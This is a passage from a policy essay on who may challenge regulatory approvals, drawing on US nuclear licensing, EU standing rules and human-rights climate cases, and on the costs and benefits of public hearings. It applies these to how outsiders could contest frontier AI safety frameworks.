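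Fasken petitioned to intervene, but the licensing board and then the commissioners rejected its petition. It appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington and lost. Texas never petitioned. After the NRC granted the licence in 2021, Fasken and Texas both sued in the federal appeals court in New Orleans, which cancelled the licence, ruling that the NRC had no power to license private storage away from a reactor.

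The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three without deciding whether the NRC had the power. The majority began with the Hobbs Act, which governs appeals against NRC licensing decisions. It lets a "party aggrieved" go to court, whereas the general law on federal agencies lets a "person" do so. Under section 189a, anyone other than the applicant becomes a party only when the NRC admits them to the case, and it had admitted neither Texas nor Fasken.

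Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared public comments to the briefs that outsiders file in other people's lawsuits. Such a brief may influence the judges, but it doesn't make its author a party, even if the court invited it. He wrote that an entity can't "bootstrap its way into judicial review" by commenting on an environmental statement.

Texas and Fasken also argued that a court should be able to stop an agency that acts entirely outside its powers, whoever brings the case. The majority accepted this exception but kept it very narrow. An objector has to show that the agency broke a specific prohibition, and can't use the exception if Congress has provided another adequate route into court. Fasken had used that route when it appealed against its exclusion, and Texas could have tried it.

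Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, thought the two had done enough to count as parties, because the environmental review was part of the licensing proceeding and the NRC had specifically answered their comments. Its final environmental statement had 684 pages, of which 173 summarised and answered public comments. He also doubted that it was fair to let an agency decide, under its own restrictive rules, who may later take it to court.

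The decision matters for any AI law that offers the public only a comment period. Suppose Congress let anyone comment on a proposed framework approval and copied the Hobbs Act's wording on appeals. The biologist comments that the English-only tests are inadequate, and the regulator dismisses the point in a sentence. The company is a party because it applied, but the biologist may not be, and she could not become one if the law had no procedure for intervening. The company could then appeal a refusal but nobody could appeal an approval, so a regulator that wanted to avoid lawsuits would have a reason to approve.

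That result isn't certain. The majority relied on the wording of the Atomic Energy Act and left open the possibility that a comment is enough when an agency writes a general rule, or perhaps in some less formal decisions about one company. The biologist's position might then depend on whether the regulator was setting a testing standard for all developers or approving one developer's framework.

Congress could remove the doubt with a clause that lets anyone who commented and is harmed by the decision seek review. European law is less restrictive. In *Stichting Varkens in Nood* (2021), a case about a Dutch pig farm, the EU Court of Justice held that a country can't bar an environmental group from court for not taking part in the consultation.

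### The clementine importer's problem

Those generous standing rules apply when people challenge a national authority's permit in a national court. Anyone who asks the EU's own courts to overturn a decision by the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models, faces a much harder test. Unless the Commission addressed the decision to her, she generally has to show that it is of "direct and individual concern" to her.

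The test for individual concern comes from *Plaumann v Commission* (1963). The Commission had refused to let West Germany lower its import duty on clementines, and Plaumann, a German importer, sued. The Court of Justice ruled that a decision concerns someone individually only if it affects them because of qualities peculiar to them, or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. Plaumann did not qualify, because anyone could start importing clementines.

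Under this test, a decision that harms more people is harder to challenge. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from several EU countries, Kenya and Fiji argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak to protect their homes and livelihoods. The Court of Justice rejected their case without considering the science. It held that although climate change might affect each family differently, that did not set any of them apart in the way *Plaumann* requires. A European who thought the Commission had accepted an inadequate AI framework would probably be denied standing for the same reason.

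A 2009 treaty change relaxed the test for some general measures, but only if they directly affect the challenger and need no further implementing steps. The relaxed test would probably not apply to a decision about one company's model.

Environmental groups can partly avoid the *Plaumann* test. A 2006 EU regulation implementing the Aarhus Convention lets a qualifying group request "internal review", in which an EU institution reconsiders an administrative act that the group believes breaks environmental law. The group must be independent and non-profit, have environmental protection as its main aim, and have existed for more than two years. It must file within eight weeks, and the institution normally has 16 weeks after that to answer.

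Internal review avoids the individual concern test because the institution addresses its answer to the group, which can then challenge the Commission in court if it refuses to change its decision. In 2021, the EU extended the procedure to members of the public who can show that the decision impairs their own rights more directly than those of the public at large. Alternatively, at least 4,000 people can support a request together if they come from at least five countries, with at least 250 from each.

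Campaigners have used internal review to challenge a product that is not tied to a particular site. TestBioTech, a German group, asked the Commission to reconsider its approval of genetically modified soybeans, which companies could sell anywhere in the EU. The Commission declined to examine many of the objections because they concerned health, but in 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the health effects of genetically modified crops could fall within environmental law for the purposes of internal review.

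A group could try to extend that reasoning to an AI model that might help someone release a virus, but the Commission could reasonably refuse because the AI Act is not mainly an environmental law. The EU could settle the matter by adding an internal review procedure to the Act.

### The Swiss women and their association

The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, has gone further in letting a group represent people threatened by a global harm. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four of its members argued that their government's weak climate policy violated their rights, since heatwaves are especially dangerous for older women.

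The judges turned away the four women. A person can bring a climate case herself only if climate change exposes her to severe effects and she has a pressing need for individual protection that the government is not providing. The judges set this threshold very high to prevent a flood of cases from people affected by warming in the same way as everyone else.

The judges accepted that the association had standing because it was lawfully established, existed to protect people from climate change, and genuinely represented those at risk. It did not have to prove that any of its members would have met the individual test. The association won on the merits, and the judges also found that Swiss courts had violated its right of access to a court by refusing to consider its complaint properly.

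This is close to what an AI campaign group would want, but the judges presented the approach as specific to climate change. They relied on decades of agreed science about its causes and effects, and on duties that governments had accepted. AI has no equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's estimates of deaths at each level of warming. The association also sued a government over its policy, so a similar AI case would challenge a country's failure to regulate developers rather than a company's framework.

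On the same day, the court rejected a case that six young people from Portugal had brought against 33 countries. It refused to hold the 32 governments other than Portugal's responsible for people outside their territory, and it rejected the claim against Portugal because the applicants had not first tried the Portuguese courts. The woman in Lagos would face the same objection about territory if she complained about European regulation.

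### Hearing people who have no right to a hearing

These constitutional and treaty rules apply to courts. An agency can hear anyone it chooses unless its own statute forbids it. The NRC once used this discretion to hold a hearing on a hazard that no one in the United States lived near.

In 1976 the NRC was considering whether to let Edlow International, acting for the Indian government, ship uranium fuel to the Tarapur nuclear plant near Bombay. India had tested a nuclear explosive two years earlier. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the Sierra Club and the Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned for a hearing because they feared that India could extract plutonium for bombs from the used fuel.

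The commissioners held that the groups had no right to a hearing, because their members shared the danger of nuclear proliferation with everyone else. But the commissioners thought the subject important enough to hold a public hearing anyway. It was a legislative hearing, with statements and questions from the commissioners, and the groups could present their evidence.

Congress built on that idea in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. For exports, the NRC must hold a hearing if one would serve the public interest and help the commissioners make the findings the law requires. The organisers of an AI hearing could apply the same test. They would have to decide only whether the biologist's evidence about testing in other languages would help, not whether she was in more danger than other people.

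The weakness is that the agency itself decides whether it needs help. A hearing also has limited value if politicians have already made up their minds. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission unanimously refused to approve more fuel exports to India's Tarapur nuclear plant, and President Carter overruled it. The Senate then fell two votes short of stopping him.

Later in 1976 the NRC applied similar thinking to reactor cases. In a dispute over the planned Pebble Springs plant in Oregon, it ruled that licensing boards could admit someone without standing whose participation would be valuable, a practice that became known as discretionary intervention. Boards have hardly ever used it. In its March proposal on contested hearings, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) identified only two grants since 2004. One went to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, which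 turned out to have standing anyway. The commissioners reversed the other on appeal in 2006, noting that nobody had obtained discretionary intervention in the previous dozen years.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore proposed to abolish this procedure. Officials argued that the law requires a hearing only for people whose interests are affected, and that assessing these requests wastes time. Opponents could reply that keeping the procedure adds little burden because boards almost never grant the requests.

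The rule of November 2026 probably still abolishes discretionary intervention. This is an inference from the National Law Review, which doesn't list the abolition among the proposals that the NRC withdrew. The test for standing is unchanged, but that doesn't show whether discretionary intervention remains, since it is for people who fail the test.

The NRC's two grants in 22 years, neither of which changed who took part, suggest that boards under pressure to finish on time rarely invite more people in. An AI law that relied on a regulator's discretion would therefore need a stronger instruction, such as a duty to admit anyone with relevant expertise unless the regulator explains why not.

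### Seven challengers to one framework

The table applies these standing tests to the framework with English-only weapons tests and few safeguards against cyberattacks. The American column covers a hypothetical case in which a federal regulator approved the framework under a law that lets harmed people sue. The European column covers one in which the European Commission accepted the framework and the challenger goes directly to the EU's courts.

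| Challenger | Best argument | US federal court | EU courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of a data centre | Noise and exhaust from the building | Weak, because a better framework would not reduce either | No; a local permit is a matter for national courts |
| User of the model | Thieves could steal her data through a poorly protected model | Possible on data security, weak on weapons | No, because anyone can become a user |
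| Employee of the developer | The company punishes her for objecting | Strong over the punishment, weak over the approval | No |
| Hospital | Criminals will use the model to attack its computers | The best private case, if it can show a substantial risk and a link to this model | No, because other hospitals face the same risk |
| State attorney general | Attacks will damage the state's own hospitals and agencies | Possible, but harder since 2023 | No; an EU member government, however, can sue without showing any special interest |
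| Campaign group | Its members face a higher risk | Only if at least one member could sue; money spent on advocacy doesn't count | No, unless the EU extends internal review to AI |
| Foreign citizen abroad | An epidemic would reach her too | Very weak, since she has the same problem as an American and the law may not protect people abroad | No, wherever she lives |

The hospital has its best chance on the cyberattack weakness, which is one of the framework's two weaknesses. Nobody in the table has a strong case about the other, the weapons tests, even though it concerns the greater potential harm. The biologist understands that weakness best, but she has no row of her own because her expertise gives her no standing.

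If an AI regulator copied the NRC's proximity presumption and measured distance from the data centre, it would presume standing for nearby residents but not for a distant hospital.

### Turbines in Memphis

People who live near data centres can already bring strong cases on matters other than AI safety. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI began running Colossus, a large data centre in south Memphis, Tennessee, where it trains its Grok models. The local grid could not yet supply enough electricity, so xAI brought in gas turbines and ran them without air permits. Local officials argued that the law exempted temporary turbines for up to a year.

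Residents of nearby neighbourhoods, many of them Black and already living among heavy industry, objected. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal non-profit, estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. In June 2025, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, it gave xAI the 60 days' notice that the Clean Air Act requires before a citizen can sue a polluter.

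The county health department had held a public hearing that spring on xAI's application for a permit. On 2 July, it approved 15 turbines until January 2027, with limits on their emissions. Opponents appealed to the local air pollution board, and a federal law also let them threaten a lawsuit. Their standing was easy to explain because they breathed the air affected by the turbines.

None of this let the turbines' neighbours raise Grok's safety. The health department could ask how much formaldehyde a turbine emits, but it had no power over what the model might help a user do. Six days after the department issued the permit, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, but this gave the neighbours no new ground for an appeal.

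Neighbours of a data centre might try the strategy that worked in *Duke Power*, using the exhaust from its turbines to get into court and then attacking the approval of the model. In *Duke Power*, though, the nuclear plants probably depended on the liability cap that the plaintiffs challenged, so striking it down could have protected the nearby lakes. If a judge cancelled the approval of one AI model, the company could train another in the same building with the same turbines. The ruling would not clean the neighbours' air, so they would fail the third part of the standing test, redressability.

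### Any person, listed groups or a public official

A law on AI frameworks could allow challenges by anyone, by groups on an approved list, or only by an official. American constitutional limits affect each option differently.

**Any person.** Congress can let anyone bring an objection to a regulator, but it can't guarantee that person an appeal to a federal court. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used a procedure open to any third party to ask the Patent Office to cancel a patent on human stem cells. It lost, and in 2014 a federal appeals court dismissed its appeal because the group did no stem cell work and had suffered no injury of its own. The patent's owner could have appealed if it had lost. An AI regulator would face the same imbalance as under a comment-only scheme, because developers could sue over its decisions but some objectors could not.

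State courts don't have to follow the federal test for standing. California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, lets any person sue a business that exposes people to certain toxic chemicals without a warning. The plaintiff must first give 60 days' notice to officials, who can take over the case, and keeps a quarter of any penalty. A citizen-suit clause added to SB 53 could follow the same model.

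California's experience also shows how people can abuse such a right. Its unfair competition law once let anyone sue on behalf of the public. In the early 2000s a law firm used it to press many small businesses, such as car repair shops, for quick settlements. In 2004 voters limited this right to people who had lost money or property. Frontier AI developers are less vulnerable than repair shops, since there are few of them and they can afford lawyers. Even so, a judge should be able to throw out weak claims early, and an AI law need not pay a reward for suing.

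A list of organisations entitled to challenge safety plans, on the Aarhus model, keeps out opportunists and limits the number of challengers the regulator faces. It suits Europe, where a group that requests internal review already becomes the addressee of the resulting decision and so can challenge it in court. In an American federal court, a listed group would still need to show an injury to itself or one of its members.

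Congress could make it easier to establish standing by giving people a right to information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted records that they believed a lobbying organisation had a legal duty to disclose. The Supreme Court let them sue because being denied information that the law promised them was a concrete injury, even though every other voter lacked the same records. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court held that Congress can't create standing merely by declaring something an injury, so a researcher would probably have to show how she would have used a missing test report. She would still have a better chance of making a company publish reports of tests it had run in other languages than of making it run such tests.

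A state attorney general has standing to enforce the state's own law because a breach of that law injures the state itself. Outsiders who want the law enforced still depend on the attorney general's willingness to act.

A law creating a federal public advocate for AI should state that the advocate can take the regulator to court. In a 1995 case about injured dock workers, the Supreme Court held that the official who ran their compensation programme could not appeal a review board's decision, because Congress had not clearly given him that right. Without a clear right to sue, an AI advocate might persuade the experts and still have no remedy if the regulator ignored them.

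Congress could also let private people sue in the government's name. The False Claims Act does this for fraud against the government and gives the person who sues a share of any money recovered. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that such a person has standing because the government has in effect assigned her part of its claim. An employee who knew that a developer had lied to the regulator about its tests could sue under a similar law without showing that she was harmed. But in 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the False Claims Act gives private people powers that only properly appointed officers may hold, and a new law would probably face the same challenge.

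These options can be combined. A regulator could accept objections from anyone and publish its reasons, and an advocate with an express right of appeal could take the strongest objections to court. The woman in Lagos could then submit hers. No constitutional rule stops an American agency from reading it, and if she knew that the model's filters failed in Yoruba, she could help the regulator more than anyone living beside the data centre.

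## Whether public challenge has made plants safer, and what it has cost

A report that a model's filters fail in Yoruba does good only if someone fixes the filters. Outsiders have long tried to change safety plans through nuclear licensing, but the effect of their challenges is hard to judge because nobody can build the same reactor twice, once with a hearing and once without. The evidence consists of a few well-documented cases, some counts of who got a hearing, and studies of delay, many by people who want faster licensing.

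One of the earliest challenges failed. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor in Michigan. According to *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Burns, 2023), the AEC's safety advisers reported that they lacked the information to be sure it could run there without danger to the public. The AEC refused to give Michigan the report and issued a construction permit anyway. Several unions intervened, but construction continued during their hearing, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled against them. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the coolant and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The unions had not predicted that fault, so a win might have prevented the accident only by stopping the reactor altogether.

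### The core cooling hearings of 1972 and 1973

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps must refill the vessel before the metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, overheat and become brittle. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the mock reactor core. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responded in June 1971 with interim limits, including a maximum calculated cladding temperature of 2,300°F.

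Local groups were already raising the problem in separate licensing cases. To settle it once for all plants, the AEC opened a public hearing on the rule itself in January 1972. About 60 groups took part jointly, with technical help from Henry Kendall, a physicist, and Daniel Ford, both of the Union of Concerned Scientists. The hearing took 125 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

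The challengers' main achievement was exposing disagreement among the government's experts. Internal memos showed that two AEC engineers, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had thought the evidence too weak to support the interim limits. Under questioning, researchers from the AEC's laboratories said they had similar doubts.

In December 1973 the AEC lowered the limit on cladding temperature to 2,200°F, capped how much of the cladding could oxidise, and required companies to make cautious assumptions in their calculations. Manufacturers switched to fuel assemblies with more, thinner rods, which run cooler, partly to meet the new limits. The Union of Concerned Scientists still thought the rule was too weak.

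The AEC's own staff had recommended 2,200°F by the end of the hearing and might have done so without any intervenors. Larger tests later showed that fuel stayed cooler than the required calculations predicted, and in 1988 the NRC allowed more realistic methods of calculation. The hearing therefore added a safety margin against a danger that proved smaller than the critics feared. The margin was still worth having in 1973, when nobody knew how the fuel would behave.

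### Byron loses its licence for nine months

Two years after Hansell wrote that the NRC had never refused a power plant licence, a licensing board refused one to Commonwealth Edison, which had nearly finished the first of two reactors at Byron, Illinois. The Rockford League of Women Voters and a coalition of local environmental groups argued that the company could not show that its contractors had done the work properly. Their witnesses included a former quality inspector for Hatfield Electric, which had installed much of the wiring.

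Edison was already reinspecting samples of the contractors' work, and the NRC's staff wanted to judge the results themselves after the hearing. The board refused to leave the question to the staff and denied the licence on 13 January 1984, because it had no confidence in the inspections at Hatfield in particular.

An appeal board overturned the denial in May. It agreed that the evidence so far could not support a licence, but thought the first board should have heard the results of the reinspection before deciding. After more hearings that summer, the first board concluded that the work was sound and approved the licence on 16 October.

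The denial delayed the plant by at most the nine months between the two decisions, since some work was still unfinished in January. Supporters of hearings can say that the intervenors forced the company to prove in public that its wiring was safe. Critics can answer that the reinspection had begun before the denial and found no serious defects, so the plant was about as safe in October as it had been in January. Both are right, but they disagree about how much it is worth to know that a plant is safe.

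### Cracked concrete at Seabrook

At the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, moisture had set off a chemical reaction that makes concrete swell and crack. In 2016 its owner, NextEra, asked the NRC to approve a method for calculating whether the affected structures were still strong enough. The method relied on tests of large concrete beams in Texas. C-10, a small Massachusetts group, petitioned for a hearing in April 2017, arguing that the Texas beams did not represent Seabrook's concrete. Victor Saouma, an engineering professor who studies the reaction, testified for the group.

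The NRC's staff approved the method in March 2019, before the hearing, which the law permits if a change poses no significant hazard. The board heard four days of evidence that September and ruled in August 2020, 40 months after the petition. It upheld the approval but added four conditions. One concerned a set of instruments that measure how much the concrete has expanded. NextEra had planned to check their accuracy in 2025 and then every ten years, but the board required checks every six months. The others dealt with faster swelling, strain on the steel reinforcement and microscopic examination of concrete samples.

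This is the clearest of the three cases, because the staff had approved the method without the conditions that came out of the hearing. The plant ran throughout, so the challenge caused no delay. Here too, there is no measured gain in safety. More frequent checks will catch a problem sooner if one develops, but no one can say how likely a problem is.

### How often challengers succeed

In its March 2026 notice, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used past records for its estimate that 60 percent of hearing requests are granted. Its forecast that a third of cases would reach an evidentiary hearing is partly a guess about the mix of future applications. Some disputes accepted for a hearing end before it takes place, for example because the company corrects its application. Opponents contest nearly every application for a large new reactor but very few routine amendments, so an average over all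 cases is a poor guide to any one type.

The notice gives no figure for how often a challenge changed or stopped a licence. Bowen and colleagues list only licences that were issued, 16 of them after mandatory NRC hearings between 2006 and 2019, which can't show whether any were refused. They name three projects that also had contested hearings, while the NRC counts four among large reactors alone.

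At least one application has been refused since 2004. Four groups objected to a planned third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland because the French utility EDF owned all of the company applying, and American law bars foreign-owned companies from holding a reactor licence. A board ruled in their favour in August 2012. The ruling did not concern safety, and the NRC's staff had already concluded that the company was ineligible.

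Challengers can also change a plant even when they lose the case. At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, rust had thinned the steel shell around the reactor. When the owner applied to run the plant for another 20 years, local groups asked for regular ultrasonic measurements of the shell. The board admitted their contention, then dismissed it as settled after the owner promised the measurements. The groups then argued that the measurements would be too infrequent, but lost before the board in 2007 and in a federal appeals court in 2011. A count of those decisions would miss the measurements the groups had obtained.

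### What the mandatory hearing cost

Critics sometimes apply figures for the mandatory hearing to every hearing. The figure they quote most comes from a 2023 study at Idaho National Laboratory, a government laboratory that develops reactors. *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan, 2025) reports the study's finding that mandatory hearings typically delayed a licence by about six months with little benefit. *The NRC Needs Congress to Cut the Red Tape on Licensing Hearings* (Norman and Burns, 2024) gives the delay as four to seven months. Because both articles rely on the same study, they do not confirm the delay independently. Finan wrote for a group that promotes advanced reactors. Burns, a former NRC chairman, also co-wrote the Columbia University study by Bowen and colleagues.

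Norman and Burns say the hearing for Hermes, a small test reactor in Tennessee, took four months and cost about $500,000. The dollar figure is the NRC's advance estimate of 1,500 staff hours multiplied by its fee of $321 an hour, or $481,500, and excludes the company's own spending. Finan notes that for Hermes 2, which has a similar design, the NRC relied on written documents and finished in ten weeks. The second hearing was about 40 percent shorter, although the familiar design may have helped as well as the new format.

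Bowen and colleagues looked most closely at Turkey Point, where a Florida utility wanted to build two reactors. Commissioners questioned the staff and the company for part of one day in December 2017. NRC technical staff spent 5,591 hours on this mandatory hearing, about 6 percent of the 89,000 hours they had spent reviewing the application. Their time on the hearing was worth about $1.47 million. The staff had finished the review a year earlier, but a contested case over the same reactors also ended in 2017, so the mandatory hearing can't account for the whole year's delay.

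According to the Columbia paper, commissioners are "highly unlikely" to discover a significant safety problem at such a hearing, especially for a design that the NRC has approved several times. Burns had taken part in these hearings, so this is an informed judgment, but it rests on how the hearings work and on examples such as Turkey Point. A count of the errors caught in the 16 hearings would be better evidence.

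### What contested hearings cost

For a rough comparison, contested cases under the old rules would cost all sides together about $3.8 million each, based on the NRC's assumption of $56.7 million a year for 15 cases.

| | Mandatory hearing | Contested case |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | $3.6 million to $4.05 million for the NRC and the company | About $3.8 million for the NRC, the company and the challengers |
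| How the authors got it | Bowen and colleagues multiplied the NRC's forecast of its hours by $300 and assumed the company spends as much | The NRC priced its own time at $158 an hour and included cases in which the board admits nobody |
| Time | Four to seven months | Sometimes a year or more |

If the NRC had also valued its time at $300 an hour, the average contested case would cost about $5 million. Cases that reach an evidentiary hearing cost more, because the average includes petitions that fail early.

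The delay is harder to estimate than the legal bill. *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards*, by NRC staff, describes how licensing slowed. Reactors that entered the process in 1965 took an average of five years and nine months to reach commercial operation, and those that entered in 1968 took an average of seven years and one month. In 1981 the economists James Quirk and Katsuaki Terasawa predicted more than 12 years for reactors that entered in 1970, and wrote that intervenors tended to lengthen the process. The history also quotes James Tourtellotte, an NRC lawyer who blamed the structure of the hearings and later led the agency's reform task force.

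In those years, reactors also became larger, environmental reviews began, demand for electricity slowed, and the accident at Three Mile Island led to new rules. Opponents also tend to contest the most troubled projects, which would run late anyway, so even a careful comparison of contested and uncontested plants could overstate the delay that hearings caused. Hansell's congressional study, which attributed the delays to builders and their finances, faced the same problem of separating causes.

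Research on construction costs mostly suggests that hearings were not the main cause of rising costs, though it doesn't test their effect directly. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down five decades of American costs. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers. Safety rules explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States and fell in South Korea, where opponents had no comparable hearings. But South Korea also built the same few designs repeatedly for one state-owned utility, which could explain the difference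 by itself.

More recent experience suggests that licensing delays mattered less than what companies did once they had a licence. Of the eight large projects that received combined licences, only Vogtle in Georgia has produced working reactors. Finan attributes its licensing delay largely to changes in the reactor's design certification. Construction then ran about seven years late, and the total cost passed $30 billion. Faster hearings for the other seven projects would have sped up licences that have not led to a finished reactor. A company with financing and customers waiting could still lose a great deal from an extra year's delay, and today's applicants may be closer to that position.

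### Lawsuits over environmental reviews

*Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) covers the 387 federal appeals court cases about environmental reviews that the Breakthrough Institute found for 2013 to 2022. The institute is a research group that favours nuclear power and faster permits. Agencies won about 80 percent of the cases, and on average 4.2 years passed between the agency's decision and the end of the lawsuit.

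To critics, the four in five lawsuits that the agency won wasted years. Supporters can point out that the agency lost the rest, so the challengers had a valid complaint in roughly 77 cases. The study doesn't show how long construction stopped, because a project can often go ahead while the judges decide. It also leaves out cases that ended in a lower court or were settled.

The rate of such lawsuits depends on which federal decisions are counted. John Ruple and Kayla Race, in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (2020), found that opponents sued over about one in 450 decisions covered by the law from 2001 to 2013, most of them minor. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson found lawsuits against 28 percent of 355 large energy and transport projects with full impact statements from 2010 to 2018. Solar farms had the highest rate, at nearly two-thirds. A frontier AI framework would resemble the large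 projects more than the minor decisions, since it is prominent and has committed opponents.

### What reviews of consultation have found

*Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008), a research review by the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, concluded that participation usually improves the quality of decisions and people's acceptance of them when officials do it well, but can reduce both when they do it badly. The evidence included a study by Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford, who scored 239 published American cases and found better results where people worked together intensively than where they only attended hearings or sent comments.

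In *Does stakeholder participation improve environmental governance?* (2023), Jens Newig and colleagues analysed 305 environmental decisions in 22 Western democracies. They scored each decision on how many people took part, how intensively participants communicated and how much power participants held. Participants' power was the most reliable predictor of stronger environmental protection in the decision.

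These reviews are the best evidence that public involvement improves decisions, but they depend on cases that someone thought interesting enough to write up. Officials may also share power more readily when they already want a strong result. Most cases concerned matters that residents know well, such as rivers, forests and waste sites, so they are weaker evidence on technical disputes such as how to calculate cladding temperature. The finding about shared power also gives little support to comment periods, because the authority keeps all the power in them.

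### Improvements and losses that leave no record

Hansell thought the prospect of a hearing made the staff work harder. If he was right, counting changed licences misses most of the benefit. Suppose 20 of 100 applications contain a serious flaw. If companies worried about a hearing fix 15 of the flaws before applying, and intervenors catch one of the remaining five, the right to a hearing has removed 16 flaws. If companies don't worry, and intervenors catch one of the 20, it has removed only one. Either way, one licence in 100 is changed.

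Oyster Creek gives some evidence for the first version, because the owner made its promise after the groups objected. Outsiders can't see improvements that companies make before anyone objects, and companies have no reason to advertise them. The NRC could learn something from its own reforms if researchers compared how often its staff send applications back for more analysis before and after the new timetable takes effect in December 2026. The comparison would be imperfect, because the agency is also losing experienced staff and changing other rules.

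Hearings can also discourage good projects. After new steam generators at the San Onofre plant in California wore out early, a licensing board ruled in May 2013 that the plan to restart the plant required a hearing. Southern California Edison closed the plant for good less than a month later, saying the ruling could add more than a year of uncertainty. Supporters of nuclear power thought legal risk had shut a reactor that could have run safely at reduced power, while opponents thought the plant was defective. No board ever decided whether it could have run safely.

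Delaying a reactor can also cause deaths if a dirtier plant runs in its place. A 1,000-megawatt reactor working 90 percent of the time produces about 3.9 billion kilowatt-hours in six months. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, in a 2007 article in *The Lancet*, estimated that European coal power caused roughly 25 deaths per billion kilowatt-hours, mostly through air pollution, and gas about three. At those rates, replacing the reactor for six months would cause about 100 deaths with coal and 12 with gas. Modern American coal plants are cleaner than the ones they studied, and a hearing causes none of these deaths if the company wasn't ready to build. But anyone who credits hearings with preventing accidents should also count deaths from delay.

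### What would carry over to AI

The core cooling hearing is the most useful precedent because it dealt with the evidence that every company had to provide. A similar hearing could decide how many languages a developer must test its filters in, so a biologist who objected to the tests would not have to repeat her objection for each model. The core cooling hearing took nearly two years, which is longer than many AI models stay in use. The resulting 2,200°F limit lasted for decades, but a standard for AI tests would need revising sooner.

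The lesson of Byron is that a public hearing can examine whether the work behind a plan was done honestly and competently. A former employee could testify that an AI developer skipped tests or recorded them carelessly, and a board could judge that without deciding how dangerous the model was. At Byron, the NRC's staff had wanted to handle the question in private, much as AI companies and their auditors would.

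Seabrook's method of adding conditions to an approval already in force would suit AI companies, since the challenge would not delay a release. It works for concrete because cracks grow slowly and engineers can inspect them again in six months. If a thief copies a model during a 40-month challenge, or someone uses it to design a weapon, a new condition comes too late.

The cost figures for reactors hardly transfer to AI. A delayed reactor accrues interest on billions of dollars and may leave a coal plant running, whereas the developer of a delayed model loses revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival. Users would also wait longer for the model's benefits, and nobody has measured what developers or users lose when a public challenge delays a model. The reactor studies at least show what to record from the start. A regulator could keep each draft framework, the objections to it, the final version,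 and the dates on which the company was ready to release. Researchers could then see which objections led to changes and how much time they took, although they would miss the flaws that a company fixed before it submitted a draft.

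## Whether open comment can work for a plan with no site, some secrets and frequent revisions

Researchers can study drafts and objections only if companies publish their drafts and someone has to answer the objections. Open comment, in which anyone may write to the decision-maker, would produce a record of both cheaply, and someone in Lagos could take part without proving legal standing. But a frontier AI framework has no site where officials could post a notice, publishing some of the evidence behind it would help an attacker, and the company may revise it before anyone has finished reading the comments.

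### Reactor designs and modified soybeans

Regulators already take comments on designs and products that are not tied to a site. An American company can ask the NRC to certify a reactor design before anyone has chosen a place to build it, and British regulators run a similar scheme called Generic Design Assessment. In the EU, a company that wants to sell a genetically modified food needs an authorisation that covers the whole market.

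| | US reactor design certification | British design assessment | EU authorisation of modified food and feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may comment | Anyone | Anyone, anonymously if they write through the regulators | Anyone |
| How long they have | Varies; 105 days for the NuScale reactor | Months or years; nearly four years for the UK HPR1000 reactor | 30 days on the official risk assessment |
| Who answers | The NRC, in a public document | The company, which aims to reply within 30 days | The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) checks whether scientific comments affect its assessment |

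The NRC certifies a reactor design by making a rule. The NRC's *Administrative review of applications* requires it to invite comments and lets the commissioners decide whether to hold a hearing. When the NRC (1995) consulted on a design called the ABWR, interested parties could still request an informal hearing before a licensing board panel.

NuScale Power applied for certification of its small reactor at the end of 2016, and the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) appeared just over six years later. The public had 105 days to comment, about 5 percent of that time. Nine people and organisations did so, including four private citizens, a plumbers' union and NuScale, and the NRC (2022) published its answers. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the agency had overlooked ways to reduce the danger from a crane dropping a reactor module during refuelling.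 The NRC disagreed, but it clarified in its environmental assessment that it had reviewed the crane. It accepted NuScale's complaint that the term "multi-unit" was confusing and added a definition to the rule.

A commenter therefore gets a reasoned reply but may not get another chance to object. In *1st Small Modular Nuclear Reactor Certified For Use In US* (McDermott, 2023), an NRC spokesman said opponents couldn't legally challenge the certified design when a company later applied to build it. But the NRC left three technical questions out of the certificate, including whether the steam generators would stay intact if the flow inside them oscillated. Whoever applies to build the reactor has to answer those questions, so a neighbour could still contest the answers.

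Britain makes the company run the comments process. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Comments Process* (2023) tells it to publish its safety submissions on a website, give every comment a reference number and send copies of the comments and replies to the regulators. If the company leaves something out of a reply for commercial or security reasons, it should explain why. The regulators have the final say on whether a comment is irrelevant. But the company has to reply to each comment only once, and someone who finds the answer unconvincing has to submit another comment.

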